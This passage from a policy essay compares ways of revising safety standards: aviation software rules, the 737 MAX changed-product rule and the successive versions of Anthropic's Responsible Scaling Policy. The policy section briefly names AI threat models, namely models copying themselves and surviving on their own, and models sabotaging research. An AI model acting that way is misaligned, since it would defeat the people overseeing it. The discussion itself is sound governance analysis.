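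This protects the aircraft against one network failing by itself. It protects less against a weakness the networks share. Three networks trained on similar pictures might all misread the same faded markings in the same way, and the computer would then find no disagreement. Paul and colleagues do not claim to have solved the general problem. Their open questions include how to put a failure probability on a neural network, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect failures in operation. The ED-324 committee faces much the same questions, and changing the form of the standard has not answered them.

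Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies, five of them on AI, and conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. The list is good evidence that engineers can write such arguments for very different products, from code generators to collision-avoidance systems, but it is not evidence that the products are safer. Several of the studies were exercises on demonstration systems, one team wrote its argument after the software existed, and the framework's developers took part in some of the studies.

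### No general acceptance yet

No regulator appears to accept the Overarching Properties as a general means of compliance. Daw, Beecher and colleagues hoped that the FAA would eventually issue an advisory circular, as it has for DO-178C. The FAA (2022) expected its research to produce training for its certification engineers and less prescriptive guidance. In July 2026, more than ten years after the first workshop, Paul and colleagues reported that the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a foundation for an alternative means of compliance. The FAA sponsored their report, but the report is not FAA policy.

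Applicants can still propose the properties for a particular product, for example through the issue papers that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. Collins Aerospace and the software company AdaCore have worked on qualifying a code generator this way, with FAA oversight.

Even the advocates never meant the properties to replace the existing standards. Holloway writes that nobody who prefers DO-178C will have to give it up. He suggests that a company trying the properties for the first time could name an existing standard as its process for achieving them. An optional rewrite like this doesn't put anyone's existing evidence at risk, but it gives regulators one more method to maintain.

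### UL 4600 and the autonomous vehicle safety case

In April 2020 UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Older vehicle standards such as ISO 26262 were written on the assumption that a human driver could step in when something went wrong.

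The developer has to produce a safety case for the whole vehicle and how the company operates it, including maintenance, remote support and passenger behaviour. The standard contains long lists of hazards, pitfalls and examples that the developer has to consider. Koopman has summed up their purpose with the question "Did you think of that?" The standard does not dictate the sensors, the software design or the number of test miles, and it sets no pass mark for safety.

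For the pedestrian pushing a bicycle at dusk, the developer might claim that the car detects people well enough in any light it is allowed to drive in. The prompts would lead the team to consider people with unusual outlines, and an independent assessor would check whether the evidence supported the claim. The company would also have to choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that reveal when an assumption is failing on the road. One might be how often the car detects a pedestrian later than the safety case assumed. If that became more frequent, the company would know that part of its argument was wrong, ideally before anyone was hurt.

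The prompts are the main difference from the Overarching Properties. They restore much of the detail that a purely general standard leaves out, and they list what developers should consider without prescribing a design. They also have to be updated as people discover new hazards. UL issued a second edition in 2022 and a third in 2023, which added material on autonomous trucks. Lists of prompts are easier to revise than a fixed method, so a rewrite of this kind can be extended piecemeal afterwards.

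UL 4600 is voluntary, and some developers of driverless vehicles have drawn on it for their own safety cases. It is hard to tell how closely they followed it, because they usually publish summaries and keep the full argument and evidence private. Its effect on safety is also unknown, because a company's crash rate also depends on its technology, which roads it chooses and how cautiously it expands, and nobody has measured the effect of the safety case separately.

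### The rewrite of the small-aircraft rules

Part 23 contains the US design rules for aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. It is binding law, unlike UL 4600 and the Overarching Properties, so its rewrite affected every company seeking approval for a new design.

The FAA set up a committee of regulators and industry representatives in 2011, and the committee recommended a rewrite in 2013. Later that year Congress ordered the FAA to finish the rewrite by December 2015. The agency missed the deadline, publishing its proposal in March 2016 and the final rule that December. The rule took effect on 30 August 2017, six years after the committee began.

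The old spin rule required an ordinary single-engine aeroplane to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn. Under the new rule, it "must not have a tendency to inadvertently depart controlled flight". The new rule arguably addresses the danger more directly, because many fatal spins begin too near the ground for any recovery. But it doesn't define a tendency or explain how to measure one, whereas test pilots knew exactly how to fly the old test.

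That detail came from ASTM International, a standards organisation, where a committee of manufacturers, regulators and other specialists wrote consensus standards with specific tests and limits. In May 2018, about eight months after the rule took effect, the FAA announced which of these standards it accepted, some only with changes. In the meantime, the FAA let companies keep using the old detailed rules as a means of compliance, though those rules were no longer law.

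ASTM can revise a test without waiting for a new federal regulation, which should help the rules keep up with technology. This also moves technical decisions from public rulemaking, where the FAA has to answer objections in print, to a committee in which manufacturers have a large role. The FAA can reject or amend a standard to prevent the rules from being weakened, so their strength depends heavily on how carefully the agency reviews each standard.

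Official evaluations have concentrated on how the FAA approves aircraft. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2020 that the FAA needed to strengthen its design reviews for small aeroplanes. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that regulatory gaps and a lack of consensus had hindered certification of new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis. The rewritten Part 23 was general about how to build an aeroplane, but it was still written with aeroplanes in mind. The FAA had originally planned to approve many air taxis under it, with special conditions for their unusual features. In 2022 it decided instead to treat those that take off vertically as a special class, with requirements set for each design.

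There is little evidence yet on whether the rewrite has made flying safer. It applies to new designs, and small aircraft often stay in use for forty years or more, so most of the fleet was designed under older rules. A change in the overall accident rate could easily come from better pilot training or new equipment in old aircraft instead.

### The missing yardstick

The main objection to all these rewrites is that general requirements leave assessors without a shared way to judge compliance. Two engineers will agree on whether a cabin has two relief valves, but they may disagree on whether a long argument shows that a neural network has Intent. A company could then get a different answer depending on which office handles its application. Daw, Beecher and colleagues expect that if applicants could present their arguments in any form they liked, authorities would find the arguments confusing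 and assess them inconsistently.

They propose three remedies. Applicants would write their arguments in a structured notation, so assessors could find the premises quickly. Authorities would build a library of approved argument patterns for common kinds of system. And companies would use the properties only for the parts of a product that existing standards handle badly, which would limit how many arguments anyone has to read.

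A common notation would make arguments easier to compare, but it would not show whether their premises are true. Approved patterns are more promising, because the second company to submit a neural-network battery monitor could be held to the same premises as the first. But as the patterns accumulate, they will start to resemble the detailed standards that the properties were meant to replace.

Daw and Holloway accept that checklists work well for mature technology, where people agree on both the goals and the methods. They see the Overarching Properties as a method for the period before such agreement exists, when an applicant has to justify the objectives as well as the evidence for meeting them. This is a good reason to keep a general method available for new technology, but it also means that regulators need their most skilled assessors when they have the least experience of the technology.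 Holloway warned in 2019 that the standard ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and practice. Three years later, Wasson and Holloway were still calling for curricula and pilot projects.

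## Which arguments favour extension, and which favour rewriting?

Rushby criticises DO-178C for not explaining why its methods are sufficient, but his work provides the best argument for keeping most of it unchanged. Aircraft software has a good safety record under the standard, and nobody knows which parts of the standard produce that record. A large change could therefore remove something that matters, perhaps without anyone noticing until much later.

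### The safety record

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reported that investigators had never blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Half of all aviation deaths once occurred when disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground, and software-based terrain warnings had largely ended such accidents.

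Aircraft software can fail without causing a crash. Rushby points to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. He estimates that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million flight hours, or more often. Essentially all of these failures came from bad requirements, not programming mistakes.

Defenders of DO-178C can reply that it is meant only to ensure that software matches its requirements, and that it does this. The reply is fair, but it narrows the premise. The record supports the objectives that check code against requirements much more than it supports the earlier step, in which engineers turn the needs of the whole system into software requirements.

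### What deserves the credit

Rushby writes that present practices are undeniably effective but that "we do not really know why". Several explanations lie outside the standard. Investigators study every accident closely, and the industry learns from their reports. Airliners resemble one another and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. Few companies build airliner systems, and most of them have long experience and a strong safety culture.

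Rushby uses a simple formula to show how such factors could matter:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, if imperfect)

Software is "imperfect" if it contains a flaw that could someday cause a safety failure. Aircraft regulators assume that imperfect software is certain to fail, so they rely on the development process to make imperfection very unlikely. For Level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours on that assumption, the process would have to leave only about one program in a billion imperfect. Rushby doubts that it does. He thinks it plausible that manufacturers' testing of whole systems and aircraft, for which developers claim no credit under the standard, keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below 1 in 1,000. With a failure rate of one in 10 million, the standard would then be leaving about 1 program in 10,000 imperfect.

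These figures are rough, and Rushby admits that he simplifies by treating failures per hour like failures per use. They still show that a standard can appear responsible for results that are partly due to unrecorded testing.

In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018), two NASA researchers working for the FAA, tested whether anyone could recover the reasons behind DO-178C's objectives. They rebuilt the standard as an explicit argument, starting with Level D and adding each stricter level in turn. For every conclusion they looked for a "warrant", an explanation of why the evidence is enough. They kept to the standard's own words where they could and avoided speculation. Where neither DO-178C nor its companion document gave a reason, they wrote a warrant that merely restated the requirement.

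They had to do this often. At Level D, for example, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect the system's requirements by demonstrating that they comply with the system's requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to the system's requirements. The reconstructed warrant is only that these demonstrations are enough for Level D. Level C requires three more demonstrations, and Level B requires one more, but the documents don't explain why Level D doesn't need them.

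Holloway and Graydon refused to guess at reasons, which may explain why they found so few. They argue that guesses would have started endless disputes. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed on little about the reasons, and on even less about which objectives belonged at which level. If the people who wrote the standard could not settle this, later readers are unlikely to. Holloway and Graydon conclude that such reasons are hard, and perhaps often impossible, to recover afterwards.

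They did recover the overall logic, which is that safety engineers make sure the requirements are safe and following DO-178C ensures the software meets them, so the software is safe. How much each objective contributes is still unknown.

### The danger of removing something that matters

The coverage tests for Level A software show how a useful function could disappear. Developers must write these tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly they exercise the code. Rushby identifies two purposes besides the obvious one of thorough testing. Tests written from vague requirements would not reach every branch of the code, so the rule forces engineers to write detailed requirements. The tests also expose code that no requirement can reach, which might do something unexpected in flight.

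Suppose a new edition let developers replace these tests with a tool that generates tests directly from the code. The tool might test the code more thoroughly than people do, but engineers would lose a reason to write detailed requirements. The measured coverage would look excellent, and this loss would happen without anyone having decided to accept it.

Much of the safety record that supporters of extension want to protect was earned under a rewritten standard, since DO-178B was, according to Holloway and Graydon, a complete rewrite of the 1985 guidance. Supporters can answer that the companies, engineers and aircraft changed much less in 1992 than the text did. That is probably true, but it suggests that an industry can withstand a rewrite when the surrounding practice stays in place.

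Ignorance is also a problem for people who extend a standard. If nobody knows why an objective works for ordinary code, nobody can be sure it will work for a new technique. The argument therefore favours keeping the old text for old uses more than applying it to new ones.

Rushby's position is closer to rewriting standards than to extending them permanently, but he wants the existing ones explained first. He advises against changing effective practices "gratuitously" and recommends writing down their rationale before making any change. He would then have future editions of DO-178C written as templates for safety arguments.

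### Transition costs, trained assessors and projects under way

A more practical argument for extension is that replacing a standard discards some of the expertise built around it. The FAA relies on engineers who work for manufacturers but hold FAA approval to check compliance on its behalf. They review software projects at set stages, and much of their skill is knowing what good evidence under DO-178 looks like. A rewrite makes part of that skill obsolete when companies most need guidance.

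However, the skills and practices that make a standard effective can weaken even if its text stays the same. Rushby warned in 2011 that companies were outsourcing software to countries without an established safety culture, where the approved engineers were outside consultants who might know less about the product.

Rewriting also creates difficulties for projects already under way. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. A rule change during those years could have forced the company to repeat finished work. Regulators usually avoid this by applying the rules in force at the date of application, but the old rules then stay in use for years after a rewrite, and assessors have to know both sets.

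Extending a standard also takes continuing work, because every exemption or special condition requires new effort. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* describes a plan to modernise the US design rules for large aeroplanes partly for this reason. Saving work is therefore an argument for extension when few unusual projects are expected, but the argument weakens as such projects become more common.

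### Assumptions that additions inherit

One argument for rewriting is that a supplement can replace the passages known to be wrong, but it leaves the rest of the core text in force, including assumptions that nobody has noticed.

Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C rests on such an assumption. The standard treats correct software as safe software, which is reasonable only if a separate process has already made the requirements safe. They say this dependence is so well hidden in the text that some of the standard's critics seem unaware of it. They also question whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more entangled with the rest of the aircraft.

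Supporters of extension can reply that committees can correct an assumption once someone points it out, but this assumption concerns the boundary between two documents, so no single passage contains it. The DO-178C supplements adapted the standard to new programming techniques but left the boundary where it was, although Rushby considered it the most vulnerable point in the process. This is evidence for the premise, though it comes from one standard.

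### Documents that interact

Two documents that are sound separately can give poor results when combined. Holloway and Graydon tried combining the supplements for one small part of their argument, the Level D step described above. The formal methods and object-oriented software supplements combined easily because their additions did not overlap. The model-based supplement was hard to combine with either because it lets developers use simulation instead of the usual evidence.

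Only one of the three pairs was easy to combine. The trial was very small, and a difficult combination is not necessarily dangerous. But it shows that the number of documents is a poor guide to how much trouble they will cause, because that depends on whether they change the same step.

A rewrite would remove only some of these interactions, because a new software standard would still have to work with separate documents on hardware, security and the aircraft as a whole. The premise is therefore strongest when the conflicting documents all modify one core text, which a single committee could replace.

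### Compliance and false confidence

An assessor who checks a product against a list can approve it when every item is complete, even if the list omits something the product needs. Rushby explains that this can happen because the underlying argument is not written down. The applicant only has to satisfy the standard, so a mismatch between the standard and the product may go unnoticed. Adding requirements can make this worse by producing more evidence, which looks reassuring whether or not it addresses the real hazard.

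Rewrites can also produce false confidence. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Rushby's largest concern about safety cases is that a custom argument gets fewer reviewers than a standard that a whole industry has debated. His templates are meant to give each product its own argument while keeping a structure that many people have examined.

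This premise supports stating the reasoning behind a standard more than it supports rewriting the standard. A committee could add the reasoning to an old standard if its members could agree on it.

### Who gains from complexity

Critics of extension sometimes add that complicated rules benefit established companies. These companies have an advantage, even if nobody sought it, because they can reuse old approvals and already employ people who know every supplement, whereas a newcomer has to learn the whole collection.

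The evidence that incumbents deliberately defend complexity is weaker. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, which represents many established manufacturers, has asked the FAA to change its internal order so that it treats DO-178 as one of several routes to software approval instead of the only one. That change would help newcomers as well as the association's members.

Companies seem to oppose particular costs more than they favour complexity. If so, they will support some rewrites and resist others, depending on what each would require them to prove again. The dispute over the rule for modified aircraft shows this more clearly than the software standards do.

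### How the changed product rule works

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A company that modifies an approved design does not usually have to prove the whole aircraft safe again. The changed product rule decides how much it has to prove, and the FAA describes its two main steps in the charter of a committee that is reviewing it:

1. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would need a "substantially complete" investigation of the design, the change is "substantial". The company needs a new type certificate, and the entire aircraft must meet current rules.
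2. For any smaller change, the altered parts and the areas they affect must meet current rules. The rest of the aircraft can keep its older approval.

The second step has exceptions. A company may use older rules if the change is not "significant", or if meeting the latest rules would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its original approval.

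Piecemeal extension is meant to bring in new safety requirements without making every improvement unaffordable. Its weakness is that a large change can go unnoticed if reviewers compare each version only with the one before. For example, if four successive versions of a hypothetical aircraft are each 10% longer than the one before, the last is 46% longer than the original.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing certified the first 737 in 1967 and has modified the design several times since. The MAX has larger engines, mounted in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that was supposed to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down automatically if the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle.

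Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS forced the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a modified 737. The team thought the process worked for separate, well-defined changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors.

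Boeing had not changed the sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and the new parts of the aircraft did not affect them, so they fell outside "the change and areas affected by the change", even though the new software depended on them. The team recommended that assessors also examine areas that *affect* a change. It also wanted the FAA to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the company shows otherwise.

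The team also found that official guidance on substantial changes concentrated on large structural alterations and did not count new software or a new role for the crew as substantial. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support the safety improvements in newer rules. Some modern requirements on human factors had applied only in part or not at all.

### How far the case supports a rewrite

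The 737 MAX is good evidence that people can follow a change-by-change process correctly and still miss a dangerous combination. It also shows that an unchanged part can become more important when something new depends on it. Both problems can arise in standards too. For example, an old objective may be adequate for its original purpose but inadequate once a supplement relies on it for another.

But the case concerns the approval of a changed product, not the editing of a standard. A supplement with a hidden conflict can contribute to a crash only after engineers and assessors apply it, and they may notice the conflict or use a cautious design that makes it harmless. However, a flawed standard can affect many products at once, so this difference does not show that editing a standard is less risky than approving a changed product.

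The crashes had several other causes. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) emphasised the panel's findings that Boeing withheld key information from pilots and regulators and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that the description of MCAS had been deliberately removed from the draft crew manual. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react faster and more effectively than the accident crews did. A full investigation under a new type certificate could have failed for the same reasons.

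MCAS was a new feature, so the existing rule already required Boeing to show that it was safe. A thorough assessment would have covered what happened if MCAS's sensor failed. The rule's narrow scope made the mistake easier to miss but did not prevent anyone from finding it.

Judging modified designs by one disaster would also be misleading. The MAX proves that hidden accumulation can happen, but not that it is common. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, noted that airliners had averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and many of those airliners were modified versions of older ones.

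### The attempt to repair the rule

In a 2020 law, Congress called for changes to the rule. The IAWG's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), from an international working group of aviation authorities, proposed improvements to the regulation and the guidance. Under one proposal, assessors would decide whether a change is substantial by comparing the new aircraft with a "reference type design", a version that had undergone a full investigation, instead of with its immediate predecessor. In the example of the lengthening aircraft, they would measure an increase of 46% instead of 10%.

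The FAA then set up a committee, with members mainly from industry, to work out the details. In the *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), the committee said it generally did not favour a reference design that differed from the product the company was modifying, because using one could discourage improvements. A new type certificate also requires the aircraft to meet current noise and emissions rules, so a company might drop a safety upgrade because the rest of the aircraft could not comply.

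The committee nevertheless drafted a test that uses the reference design. For large aeroplanes, a change "or accumulation of changes" would be substantial if it affected at least three of five characteristics:

- the main physical configuration or overall construction
- the airframe, for example a fuselage more than 40% longer or a wing area more than 30% larger
- the aircraft's critical systems or the way the crew interacts with them
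- the principles by which the engines work
- thrust or maximum take-off weight, if it changes by more than 45%

This would make gradual growth easier to detect, but it would probably not have caught MCAS, because the committee says a change to an aircraft's systems would not be substantial on its own. The committee also recommended better methods for finding the areas connected to a change, and these are more relevant to that failure than a new threshold for starting again.

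According to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, the FAA aimed to finish its update by the end of 2025, but it missed that date. The committee delivered further recommendations on 8 July 2026 in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report*, and the guidance it wanted to amend still dated from 2016.

The new definition of a significant change would explicitly account for all relevant earlier changes to the product. It would also stop assessors from considering how much the regulations had changed in the meantime. A design could then fall further behind current rules without its next modification being treated as more significant. The committee may have a good reason for this, since a company controls its own changes and not the regulator's. But the definition would leave unsolved one of the problems the 2019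 review identified.

### Why additions usually win

Political scientists have studied the same pattern in laws and public institutions. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe four ways rules change. In *displacement*, new rules replace old ones. In *layering*, people add new rules beside or on top of the old ones. In *drift*, the rules stay the same but their effects change because the world has changed. In *conversion*, people use the old rules for a new purpose.

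They predict which kind of change is likely based on whether defenders of the old rules can block a replacement and how much freedom people have to interpret the rules.

| | Little freedom to interpret | Much freedom to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

DO-178C fits the top left of the table. Its committee worked by consensus, so companies with a stake in the old text could resist a replacement. Assessors check specific objectives, which makes it hard to stretch the text to cover a new technique. A supplement was the change that the fewest people had reason to oppose.

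The changed product rule looks more like drift. The 2019 review found that key terms such as "substantial" and "affect" were open to wide interpretation, and that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply them. The guidance stayed focused on structure while aircraft came to depend more on software. The rule covered less of what mattered each time the technology changed, so it became weaker without anyone having to vote for that.

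The theory also helps explain the rewrite of the US small-aircraft rules. Congress had ordered it and industry wanted it, so few people had both the power and the motive to block it. By contrast, a new reference design for airliners would impose costs on the companies that advise the FAA on it.

Committees often add to a standard because additions are the only changes that nobody will block. An addition chosen for this reason may still be safer than a rewrite, but the committee's choice is not evidence that it is.

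### When each argument holds

A good safety record is a reason to keep a standard for products like those it has already been used for, provided that the people and habits around the standard are still there, but it is a poor reason to apply the standard to a product that works differently. Rushby says in *Scientific Certification* that standards work well in fields that are stable or change slowly, and are less suitable for novel problems and methods. A standard only a few years old has little safety record to preserve, although replacing it can still disrupt projects and waste training.

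To justify a rewrite, someone has to identify a false assumption, show that it affects much of the core, and say what should replace it. A long list of supplements is not enough. If the assumption affects only one part of a product, as with the trained networks that ED-324 covers, a committee can rewrite the rules for that part and keep the rest. If nobody can yet say what would count as good evidence, rewriting would discard a tested text without producing a better one.

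When the danger comes from interactions, neither a new edition nor another supplement will help unless someone is responsible for examining the whole. Both sides also benefit from finding out the unknown reasons for old rules before the people who remember them retire. This is much easier with a young standard, because the people who wrote it can still explain what each requirement was for.

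## How have AI companies revised their own safety frameworks?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had issued eight more versions by July 2026. The policy is the easiest framework to study because the company keeps the old versions online and explains most of its changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

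### The original if-then design

Anthropic wanted its safety framework to cover dangers that did not exist yet, whereas aviation committees mostly write rules for techniques that companies already use. In announcing version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic (2026) describes the original commitments as conditional. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could run a copy of the model without any filters.

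Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about the models that would need them. The threat of a pause backed the whole system. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

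Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. It expected that no company could implement some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed, so the policy depended on political as well as technical predictions.

According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the commitment allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

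### Nine versions in less than three years

The dates below come from the log on Anthropic's website and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards, and a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
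| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new weapons threshold, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer insiders covered by the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | "Comprehensive rewrite" |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board |
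| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined again, and new rules on who sees the full risk reports |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy moved from prescribing techniques towards setting objectives. Anthropic stopped listing particular tests in advance and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold, an idea it took from safety cases. It also turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

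With the same update, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to show that a model was short of a threshold by the required safety margin, a factor of about six in scale.

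Version 2.0 then relaxed two of the rules that Anthropic had broken. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, since rushed tests can be poor and nobody could measure the margin reliably. But a company that breaks a rule and then loosens it needs better evidence than its own account. Anthropic did at least publish its lapses, which let outsiders notice that the relaxed rules were ones it had broken.

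In the next update, version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it considered this unnecessarily complex. Its website nevertheless describes version 2.1 as a set of "minor updates".

### A footnote about insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed only a footnote, but it determined which thieves Anthropic had to guard against under ASL-3. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

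On 14 May 2025, the standard stopped requiring protection against, for example, a skilled engineer with no links to any government who copies a model's weights to sell them.

Anthropic argued that the main biological danger was large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a widely shared trick for defeating the filters was a more likely cause of this than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For AI that automates research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the model itself.

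This argument about the threat has merit, but it is incomplete. Having few capable insiders makes theft less likely but no less harmful, because one stolen copy could reach many users. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, in the same month that its ASL-3 safeguards took effect.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three main reasons for starting again.

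Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because making a weapon also takes practical skill. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. The company had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade others to act.

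Governments had also moved slowly, and US policy prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund add a fourth reason. If declaring a threshold crossed could force Anthropic to pause, its staff had an incentive not to declare it. A rule meant to make the company cautious could therefore distort the evidence the rule depended on.

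The ambiguity of the thresholds is the best reason for a rewrite. Every if-then commitment in the original design assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous, so no addition could have fixed the design. The argument about safeguards is different, because a safeguard can be necessary even if a company lacks the means to implement it. Anthropic answered that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones might set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

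### What the rewrite added and what it loosened

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other safety work, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

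The binding commitments changed as follows:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
| Pausing when risks are too high | Implied, subject to the exception for competitors' conduct | No general commitment |
| Security against theft by states | Company commitment for later models | Recommendation to the industry |
| AI that could replace an entry-level researcher | A threshold requiring a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
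| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Under its old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind.

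On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only a more demanding research threshold. Anthropic had already volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage by such models, so much of the work continued, but the company was no longer obliged to show that the risks were acceptable.

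The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy without explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice.

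### Assessments of the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework at first but became more favourable as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than admitting to a high risk in a long report. They gave this worry less weight because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it be honest about that.

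Their reply shows that the old promise was weak, but it doesn't show that the new documents are an adequate substitute. A company may work hard to avoid breaking a promise even if few people expect it to accept the full consequences. Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop better filters against biological misuse.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that the biggest change in that version was the retreat from implied commitments to pause. Williams and Freund report that he stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and does not expect sufficient regulation soon. The argument for his approach is that people who understand a technology poorly are likely to commit to the wrong things. Staff may then work on an impressive but unimportant safeguard while ordinary weaknesses remain. Ambitious goals that they can reach may achieve more.

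One objection is that flexibility also lets a company do very little. Outsiders can compare companies' roadmaps and reports and criticise the poor ones, but only if the published versions contain enough detail to judge them.

Other critics felt misled because Anthropic had let people believe that its pause commitment was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund accept this complaint, though they largely agree with the reasons for the change. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly answers that last point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on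 how fast AI can improve itself.

### The new documents in use

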